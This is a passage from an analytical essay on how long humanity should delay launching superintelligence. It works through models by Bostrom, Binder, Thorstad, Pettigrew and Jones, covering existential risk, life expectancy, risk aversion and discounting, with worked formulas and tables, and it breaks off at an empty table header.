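Even when a delay moves the end date, the background hazard during a year of waiting can cancel that year's value. If the rest of the future is worth a million present years, a hazard of one in a million a year is enough, because the expected loss is one present year. Ord makes the matching point that advancing progress could be good even if it brought all later risks forward, provided it avoided the risk of the year it skipped.

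Skipping an early period of humanity's future is a pure loss only if nothing could end that future during the period. The distinction between state risk, which grows with the time spent in a state, and transition risk, which comes from the transition itself, therefore matters as much as the date when humanity's future ends.

Finally, the waiting years may be bad. Ord's curve can include the welfare of animals and can fall below zero, so someone who thinks that suffering on farms outweighs everything good in the present world would give u a negative value. On that view, a delay that also moves the end date adds another bad year and lowers the total. If the end date is fixed and the final years before it would be miserable, a delay replaces one of them with a year like today, which could be an improvement.

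### Whether the effects last

The calculations rely on the assumption that a delay today will still make a difference when the future ends, perhaps billions of years from now. Critics find this implausible because the effects of ordinary good works, such as health programmes, seem to fade within decades or centuries. They also object that nobody could test a claim about effects a billion years away.

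A partial reply is that a health programme leaves most of the world's development unchanged, while the thought experiment shifts all of it in time. The quality of life in the year 3000 will depend on the technology, institutions and knowledge that people have by then, not on the date itself. If all of these are a year behind, it is hard to say what would close the gap. The reply is weaker for delays in the real world. Slowing research at the frontier in many fields might have lasting effects, but a country that falls behind can often catch up by copying others.

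Ord also allows for effects that fade. If the world returns to its old schedule at some later date, the delay changes the total by u minus the value of a year at that date. In the five-period example, suppose the world catches up after period 3. The values are then 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 13. The loss is 2 where a lasting delay with a fixed end date would have lost 4. If the delay fades well before the end, it no longer matters which kind of end date applies. (Bostrom's argument is about an effect of this kind, as Ord points out, because an earlier start brings forward the time when civilisation reaches its full size without changing how the stars later burn out.)

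The sceptic's position is harder to defend for extinction, because nobody would be left to undo it. An action with a 1 percent chance of causing immediate extinction reduces the expected value of the year 2500 by 1 percent. To avoid this conclusion, the sceptic could say that no realistic action changes the risk noticeably, or that humanity will probably be extinct by 2500 anyway. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million can give the first reply, but someone who thinks the transition carries even a 5 percent risk cannot.

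*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives the sceptic another argument. It argues that preventing extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but need not make astronomically good worlds much more likely. On this view, most of the probability would probably move to worlds slightly better than those in which humans die out soon.

This is a fair challenge to Bostrom's fifth claim, since a civilisation that narrowly survives one danger may well fall to the next. But the stakes are small only if a vast future after survival is extremely unlikely, and the essay's starting assumption about neighbouring worlds doesn't seem enough to show that.

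### How much future a success would buy

The philosopher David Thorstad turns the worry about later dangers into a model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

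Suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting both this century and everything after it, so the gain is exactly f × v. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. The higher the starting risk, the less each percentage point of reduction is worth. If r is 20 percent, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 5 percent of a century, or five years. Bostrom estimated that a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

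Even if later centuries are better than this one, reducing existential risk adds relatively little value while the risk stays high. Thorstad calculates that if the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 49,950 when it is 0.2 percent. People who believe that existential risk is very high therefore find it harder to show that the stakes are astronomical.

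The natural argument that the stakes are still high is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the figure falls to 3, and if it lasts for fifty, to 0.1. The stakes are therefore high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

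Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He also argues that settling other planets would protect people mainly against natural disasters. He cites Ord's estimate that these carry a risk of only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Ord is more hopeful that settlements across many galaxies would survive disasters that destroyed any one of them. But on his account, the groups of galaxies become fully isolated from one another only after about 150 billion years, and until then war or ideology could spread between them.

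Thorstad's argument has an important gap when applied to the launch of superintelligence, because he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that can manage the risks. That possibility is why many people expect a successful launch to be so valuable. His paper shows how much the case for a careful launch depends on what happens after a success, but it doesn't refute that case. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, there would be no astronomical future to protect, and the lives people live while waiting would matter a lot.

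The hypothesis also weakens the case for delay, because if the transition ends the perils, each year of waiting prolongs them by a year.

### If AI carries the future on

Another objection is that even if the future could be vast, an AI takeover would not necessarily destroy it. Unlike an asteroid that kills everyone, AI systems that replace humanity might settle the galaxies themselves and have experiences as valuable as ours. A utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species therefore can't treat the takeover as the loss of the whole future. On this view, the usual argument for delaying AI relies on an unstated preference for humans, similar to one generation's refusal to make way for the next.

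The most direct reply is that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would care about creating welfare. The objector can answer that an AI civilisation could also turn out better than ours. That is true, but this uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equal in expected value, so both sides still have to estimate the difference.

Binder's model can include that estimate. Let k be the expected value of a future under AI control, as a fraction of the value of a successful transition. A takeover then loses only 1 − k of that value, so the transition risk p becomes p × (1 − k). The background hazard is not reduced if it would destroy both humans and AI.

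Suppose k is 90 percent, a very favourable view of AI successors. A transition risk of 20 percent then counts as only 2 percent. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the best delay falls from 30 years to about 7 with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and from 8 years to zero with a hazard of 1 percent. The objection can therefore change the verdict even if AI successors would not be quite as good as humans. If k is only 10 percent, the objection changes little, and the best delays are about 29 years at the lower hazard and 7 years at the higher one.

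An AI takeover that killed everyone would still be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But their interests lack the astronomical weight that Bostrom's argument gives to future lives, and they could also gain from an earlier launch.

### Futures that are worse than none

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) challenges Bostrom's second claim, that the future lives would be worth living. He points out that a long future could contain vast happiness or vast misery. Efforts to prevent extinction make both more likely, even if they raise the chance of misery by less.

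Someone who maximises expected value can accept this if the good outweighs the bad on average. A risk-averse rule gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Pettigrew argues that even with the same probabilities and values, such a rule can recommend hastening human extinction, and that morality requires us to be risk-averse.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let extinction be worth 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one −100. If humanity survives, the chance of happiness is two thirds and the chance of misery one third, so survival has an expected value of about 33. Now take a rule that starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Survival is then worth

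−100 + (2/3)² × 200 ≈ −11

which is worse than extinction.

Pettigrew presents the argument for hastening extinction as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a priority, and not as advice to hasten extinction. He writes in the abstract of *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that he expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the theory of value or the consequentialism behind it, but he remains agnostic about what to infer from the argument.

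One argument for a cautious rule is that a person who chooses for others may have reason to respect their caution. This argument is weaker here because the choice partly determines which future people will exist, so there is no fixed group whose attitudes could settle how cautious to be. The rule could still be right, since someone might be risk-averse about the value of the future for other reasons.

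The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Suppose people improved their institutions during the delay enough to raise the chance that survival leads to a happy future from two thirds to three quarters. Under the same rule, survival would then be worth 12.5, which is better than extinction. A delay that only makes survival more likely can look bad to a risk-averse person if the future after it is as uncertain as before. The case for waiting would then depend on whether the extra time makes a miserable future less likely.

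## What delay means for people already alive

The person-affecting view excludes people who may never exist, which removes nearly all of the enormous numbers above. That leaves about eight billion people, most of whom will die within decades unless medicine improves greatly.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out how long a delay would be best for people already alive. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he says at the top of the forum version "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens or the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

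He uses a comparison with risky surgery to identify the variables: the death rate during the wait, how fast safety improves, the length and quality of life after a success, and people's tolerance for risk. The simplest version of the model uses only life expectancy.

### Now or never

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. (World life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median person is a little over 30.) Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

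If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. If life were also better, so that each year after the launch was worth two present years, the limit in the 60-year case would rise to 67 percent.

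The 97 percent figure, which has attracted most of the attention, compares an immediate launch with no launch at all, but hardly anyone has only those two options. A person who would accept a 90 percent risk from an immediate launch over certain death in 40 years could still much prefer to wait ten years and face a 30 percent risk.

### The best date

To find the best date, Bostrom gives people a constant death rate m₀ before the launch and a lower one, m₁, after a success. The transition risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

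(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

This is the earlier formula for valuing the waiting years, with ordinary death rates in place of the background hazard. The value of a success is now the life expectancy after it, 1/m₁. The best date is

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

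In this example, the transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The death rates are m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and m₁ = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, and r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105. The expression inside the logarithm is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243 ≈ 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by r gives about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

Expected remaining life is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with a launch after 9.4 years. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to about 2 percent, but more than half of the people alive today would die before the launch in this model, so expected remaining life would be only about 670 years.

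Binder's rule gives a very different date for the same technology. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would delay the launch for about 38 years, until the risk was below 1 percent. The two calculations treat AI the same way, but their dates differ because most people alive today would die during a wait that humanity as a whole can survive. In Bostrom's model, an individual's chance of dying each year is 25 times the background hazard in Binder's calculation.

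The table shows the best delay for other values, still without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
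| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

One of these numbers differs from the published one. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's forum copy lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The other entries match the formula, so the 14.3 looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect his argument.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, people should insist on a much lower risk, but they don't have to wait long for it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 99 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about a year, when the risk is about half a percent. When progress is slow, each year of waiting loses more lives than it saves. With the same starting risk, any delay is a mistake if the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year.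 The best delay for that starting risk is longest, at just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 7.5 percent a year.

Slow progress also produces the most disturbing results. With a starting risk of 80 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the launch in the model comes after 14 years, when the risk is still 69 percent.

### People do not die at a constant rate

A constant death rate of 2.5 percent makes the algebra simple, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. It implies that about 200 million of the people now alive will die in the coming year, or more than 550,000 a day. Bostrom's figure for actual deaths is 170,000 a day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. People can have an average of 40 years left even with this lower death rate today, because most of their risk comes in old age.

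This affects the best date, since whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and may be around 1 percent in fifteen or twenty years. Using that rate instead of 2.5 percent, the best delay in the worked example is about 17 years rather than 9.4. This is the author's own rough calculation, and it still assumes that everyone who lives to see a success gets 1,400 years. The conclusion still holds that people alive today should want a shorter delay than Binder's rule recommends, but Bostrom's description of the typical result as "a single-digit number of years" looks unreliable.

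### When extra years are worth less

So far a life of 1,400 years has counted exactly 35 times as much as one of 40, but most people seem to value additional years less the more they already have. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

He models this by raising the number of years to a power below one. His middle value for that power is 0.74, based on estimates from health economics. In the now-or-never choice, this makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the limit falls from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

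The change is also modest in his timing results. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. These results, like the variants that follow, include a 3 percent discount rate and assume that life after a success is twice as good as it is now, so they are not directly comparable with the 9.4 years above.

This is mild caution. Someone with these preferences would reject the coin flip for double their remaining life, but accept it for slightly more than two and a half times as much. Health economists usually ask about lifespans people can imagine living, so nobody knows whether the same curve continues to 1,400 years. If it flattens much earlier, the tolerable risk could be far lower.

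### A pause at the end

Bostrom also models a pause between building AGI and launching it, during which he expects an early burst of safety progress. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and by 2 percent a year after that.

In the model, the best pause is often a few months or a little over a year. Many of the best pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the points at which the assumed rate of safety progress drops. The model therefore supports the general advice to pause while safety work is going unusually well and end the pause when that work slows down, but it provides no independent evidence that the slowdown will come after about 1.3 years.

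If people could also make AGI arrive sooner, doing so would often be better under the model. With a 50 percent starting risk, AGI due in five years and safety progress of 5 percent a year until then, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this general pattern of moving fast and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 percent, however, it is better not to speed up at all.

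The first half of this advice is riskier than the second. It depends on the burst of safety progress arriving whenever the system does, even if researchers have had five fewer years to prepare, and on somebody being able to pause at the end, when competition may be strongest. A developer who follows the first half and then cannot follow the second has given up the earlier safety work for nothing.

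### When death rates change

Death rates before the launch could fall if ordinary medicine improved, or rise if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous. The table gives the best pause in the same scenario, with AGI due in five years. Risk here means the risk if the launch happened today.

| Death rate once AGI is available | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1 in 40 a year | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
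| Falls to 1 in 1,400 a year | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 13.6 years |
| Doubles to 1 in 20 a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The best delay stays fairly short even when people almost stop dying. Bostrom attributes this partly to the early burst of safety progress and partly to the discount rate. Without discounting, there would be no reason to take any risk if death rates were as low as AI could make them and life would be no better after the transition. The best delay in the formula would then be infinite, as long as the risk kept falling.

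Even an expected improvement can have much the same effect. If it became clear that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. The last 45 of those years would bring only about as many deaths as four and a half years do now. It might then make sense to use all 50 years to make AI safe.

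### Testing before launch

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who, unlike those in the variants above, doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Each time safety work lowers the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk.

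At the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Such a test can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but it doesn't help much to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one of the eight scenarios, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because good results make it worthwhile to launch sooner. Expected utility rises in every scenario, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. Bostrom says these gains are small because he assumed only a few, rather insensitive tests. He adds that a test is useful only if the people in charge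 are willing to act on a bad result.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for an individual may be earlier or later than the best date for the average person. In the undiscounted formula, with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want a delay of nearly 13 years. People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, which favors an earlier date for them.

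Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier date. He argues that although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The old are not obviously worse off, though. They have little time left, but they have already had most of a life. Bostrom argues that years already lived should not reduce a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less. The total length of a life could matter instead, and by that measure the two are equally badly off.

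On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. This would favour a much longer delay, because the transition would put the normal lifespan of the young at risk and offer the old little benefit. Bostrom replies that old age now looks unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which a successful transition might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to stay alive, but weaker evidence about whether the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the fortieth.

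### Money and years of life

The economist Charles Jones (2024) examines the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which considers a society that can choose how long to run an AI technology. While the technology runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and there is a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. Bostrom summarises the result in a footnote, saying that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

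The reason is that growth makes life more worth protecting. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so society should stop when v reaches 10 (10 percent divided by 1 percent). Jones starts v at about 6, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

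| Curvature γ | Best running time | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2% |

People with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With γ = 2, they would stop after less than five years. Both values are common in economics, yet the choice between them determines whether the society is reckless or careful.

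A sudden increase to unlimited wealth wouldn't change this much. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. On the same assumptions, infinite consumption would justify a one-off risk of at most 14 percent when γ is 2, or 8 percent when γ is 3.

Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because an extra dollar is worth little to someone who is already rich, while an extra year gives them more time to enjoy their wealth. If AI halved the death rate and changed nothing else, life expectancy would double, and someone who weighed all years equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly when AI is allowed to reduce mortality. The value of longer lives explains most of the gap between the cautious results above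 and Bostrom's 97 percent. Almost all the benefit in his model comes from medicine, and he applies much weaker curvature to years of life (an exponent of 0.74) than economists usually apply to consumption.

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. By the usual estimates of what people will pay for safety, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth more than a year of GDP per person, even if future generations are given no weight. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

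Spending of this kind could help living people more than a long delay would. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9, cuts the risk at launch from 19 percent to 3, and raises expected remaining life from about 910 years to about 1,230. It is unknown whether money could speed up safety work that much. But the comparison suggests that people who care only about the living should consider how to speed up safety progress as well as when to launch.

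### Whether the medicine would come

Bostrom's model depends on how much a success would improve people's health, and nobody has yet seen superintelligent medicine. The exact life expectancy after the launch has little effect on the best delay unless the gain is small. In the worked example, the best delay is 9.4 years if life expectancy after the launch is 1,400 years, about 11 years if it is 200, and about 9 years if people never die. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the best delay would be almost 20 years.

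Doubt about the medicine doesn't change the result much either. If there is only a 10 percent chance of the 1,400-year lives, and success otherwise gives people 60 years, the average is still 194 years and the best delay is about 11 years. Most of that average comes from the small chance of a very long life. Bostrom's older argument about the galaxies relies in the same way on a small chance of a vast future, so readers who distrust that reasoning should distrust this calculation too.

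Treatments would also take time to develop and reach people. If death rates stayed the same for 20 years after a successful launch, the value of success would fall by more than a third, but the best launch date would move by only about two months, because people would have to live through those 20 years whenever the launch happened.

A more serious gap is that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to improve greatly without superintelligence. He agrees that such improvement could justify a much longer delay, and he calculates the effect, but most of his tables assume it won't happen. If medical advances of this kind raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best delay in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Weaker AI systems might well contribute to these advances, so a delay that stopped only the most powerful systems could lead to fewer deaths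 than the model implies.

### Killing many people to lengthen a few lives

In the now-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, yet the model implies that this would be worthwhile, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40.

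Killing 97 percent of people is monstrous, but a 97 percent chance of killing everyone looks worse still to anyone who cares even a little about the future, because 3 percent who survive for certain can have children and rebuild. The objection also applies to the timing model, where launching at a 19 percent risk has the same expected life-years as killing 19 percent of people to give the others very long lives.

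One can reply that killing people is different from allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. A shared gamble also leaves no group of survivors who profit from the deaths of the rest, and some people care about that kind of equality. Neither reply justifies using the 97 percent figure as a guide to action, because both suggest that the number of life-years is not the only thing that matters morally. If other things matter too, a calculation that only adds up life-years cannot show that a risk is acceptable. The threshold was derived only to show when the risk would raise life expectancy.

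A related complaint in the comments on Bostrom's forum copy is that the same reasoning implies every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. But for people with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 3 percent, and no earlier generation had a method that came close to that. The complaint does apply to a generation that could expect much longer lives from a success. If people could gain a million years, a 1 in 20,000 chance would be enough, unless they valued the later years less.

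### What people want besides their own survival

In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. A count of life-years leaves out these wishes. He adds that the patient should decide in the surgery comparison, but the model has a utilitarian planner decide instead.

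Bostrom replies that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He has not yet written the impersonal analysis, to which he leaves the wish that humanity should continue. As for the patient, he says one can analyse a choice to inform whoever ends up making it.

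The reply about humanity's future is the weakest of these. If living people want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate the wishes of people who already exist. The person-affecting view has to count that, at least if people's interests include what they care about as well as how they feel. On that assumption, the model leaves out part of the view it is meant to apply.

Commenters disagree about how strongly people hold this wish. One thinks almost any politician would regard it as catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another points to falling birth rates and how little governments spend on the distant future. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Low spending is poor evidence that people don't care about the distant future, because they may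 care but doubt that they can do anything for it.

Even a moderate wish changes the result. Suppose that living people together value humanity's survival beyond their own lifetimes as much as another 1,400 years of life each, and that they don't mind when the transition happens. In the worked example, the model's best date would move from about 9 years to about 16. (This is the author's own extension, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent.)

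Haggstrom is harsher about the whole exercise. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then say he was only exploring one perspective. He thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would reject the question if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and would not name even 1 percent.

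In the comments, Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his considered view. He treats it as one part of a more complex ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies, as he says he did for the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, and people who dislike its starting point can still learn how much that starting point matters.

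It defends the paper's wording less completely. A commenter points out that some of the paper's central sentences drop the condition. Bostrom writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding the condition that only existing people's years of life count. His motto about harbours also reads like advice, although he offers it only as a possible practical upshot. Haggstrom's fear that policymakers will quote such lines without the assumptions behind them seems realistic.

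## How discounting changes the verdict

Most of the results so far count a year of life equally whenever someone lives it. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, and the discount rate is the proportion by which that weight falls each year. At 3 percent, a benefit 100 years away has about 5 percent of the weight it would have today. Discounting has several justifications, some of which may apply to money but not to lives.

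### Why later benefits might count for less

Pure time preference means giving less weight to welfare merely because it comes later. Frank Ramsey, the mathematician and philosopher who began this part of economics with *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit agreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and in later work with the economist Tyler Cowen. Parfit and Cowen ask you to imagine learning at 21 that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death in her time would outweigh hundreds of millions of deaths now.

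Another reason is that people may be richer later, so an extra dollar would do them less good. The Ramsey rule combines this with pure time preference:

discount rate for money = d + γ × g

Here d is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and γ is 2. In 50 years people will be 2.7 times as rich, and an extra dollar will be worth 1/2.7², or about 14 percent, of what it is worth today. That gives a discount rate of about 4 percent with no impatience at all. If people were becoming poorer, g would be negative and later dollars could count for more. (If nobody knows how fast consumption will grow, there is no single right rate to use.)

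Hardly anyone disputes this effect, although economists disagree about its size. Parfit argued that people should state it separately, because it depends on the recipients being better off, whatever the date. The effect applies only to money, so a model that adds up years of life or welfare doesn't need the term γ × g.

Finally, we might discount later benefits because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. Even people who reject pure time preference accept this reason, because it only multiplies a benefit by the probability that someone will be there to enjoy it.

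The best-known dispute about these numbers concerned climate change. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern, rejected pure time preference but included 0.1 percent a year for the chance of extinction, which implies a risk of almost 10 percent per century. With γ = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, its discount rate for money was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the returns people get on investments. He used a time preference of 1.5 percent, γ = 2 and growth of about 2 percent, which give a rate of 5.5 percent.

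Damage of $1,000 in a century is worth about $250 today at Stern's discount rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. Most of that gap comes from γ × g, the part of the rate that accounts for economic growth, which doesn't apply when the loss is in lives. For lives, only the rate of pure time preference applies, which is 0.1 percent a year for Stern and 1.5 percent for Nordhaus. A life in 100 years therefore has about 90 percent of its present weight for Stern and 22 percent for Nordhaus.

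### Counting extinction only once

Models of risky transitions usually contain the hazard rate already, so anyone who also puts it into the discount rate counts it twice. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance that anyone is alive in a century is 37 percent. Discounting by another 1 percent a year for the same danger would reduce the weight on outcomes a century away to about 14 percent.

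In the earlier example from Binder's model with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, mistakenly counting the hazard twice shortens the best wait from 30 years to 23. Individual mortality should also be counted only once. Bostrom leaves it out of his discount rate because his model already multiplies each later year by the chance of living to see it.

A fixed discount rate also should not include any risk that the delay itself changes. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year is the same whether humanity launches superintelligence tomorrow or in 50 years. Including the transition risk in such a rate would leave the main benefit of waiting out of the calculation.

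### When impatience postpones a launch

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people who discount the future want to launch later than people who don't. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the best wait in Bostrom's tables from 9.4 years to 11.3. The danger of a launch is immediate, while nearly all of its benefit is extra years of life in the distant future, so discounting shrinks the benefit much more than the danger.

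In the now-or-never choice, discounting at 3 percent makes a remaining life of 1,400 years worth about 33 years of present life and one of 40 years worth about 18, so the long life is worth only 1.8 times as much as the short one. The highest risk worth accepting falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, a far bigger change than Bostrom's curve for the value of extra years produces.

Discounting can make the best wait very long. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice is to wait 142 years. About 3 percent of today's people would still be alive by then in the model, so this is practically advice not to launch.

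Discounting can shorten the best wait, rather than lengthen it, if the transition also makes life better. Suppose each year after a successful launch is worth two present years. The best wait is then about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3 percent discount rate. Waiting in this case delays a better life as well as a longer one, and that delay matters more to people who discount the future.

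Bostrom notes that this reversal happens when the improvement is "sufficiently large". How large follows from the earlier condition for waiting. (The algebra is the author's own, and it reproduces Bostrom's figures.) Let q be the number of present years that one year after success is worth. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, r is safety progress and p is the current risk. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

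(m₁ + d) / q + r × p > (m₀ + d) × (1 − p)

and the best time to launch is when p has fallen to

p* = (m₀ + d − (m₁ + d)/q) / (m₀ + d + r)

This is a weighted average of two risks. The first, with weight m₀ + r, is (m₀ − m₁/q) / (m₀ + r), the risk at which a perfectly patient person would launch. The second, with weight d, is 1 − 1/q. Someone who cared only about the next moment would accept this second risk, because launching gives him a life q times as good with probability 1 − p, and waiting gives him his present life for certain.

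A higher discount rate moves the acceptable risk towards 1 − 1/q. If life would be no better after the launch, 1 − 1/q is zero, so discounting always makes people more careful. If life would be twice as good, it is 50 percent, well above the 19 percent at which a patient person would launch. Discounting hastens the launch whenever 1 − 1/q is the larger of the two risks, which simplifies to

q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁) / r

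In the example, m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243 and r is 0.105, so the turning point is about 1.23. If life after the launch is better by exactly that factor, the best wait is 9.3 years at any discount rate. When safety progress is only 1 percent a year, the turning point rises to 3.4.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Quality of life after success | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
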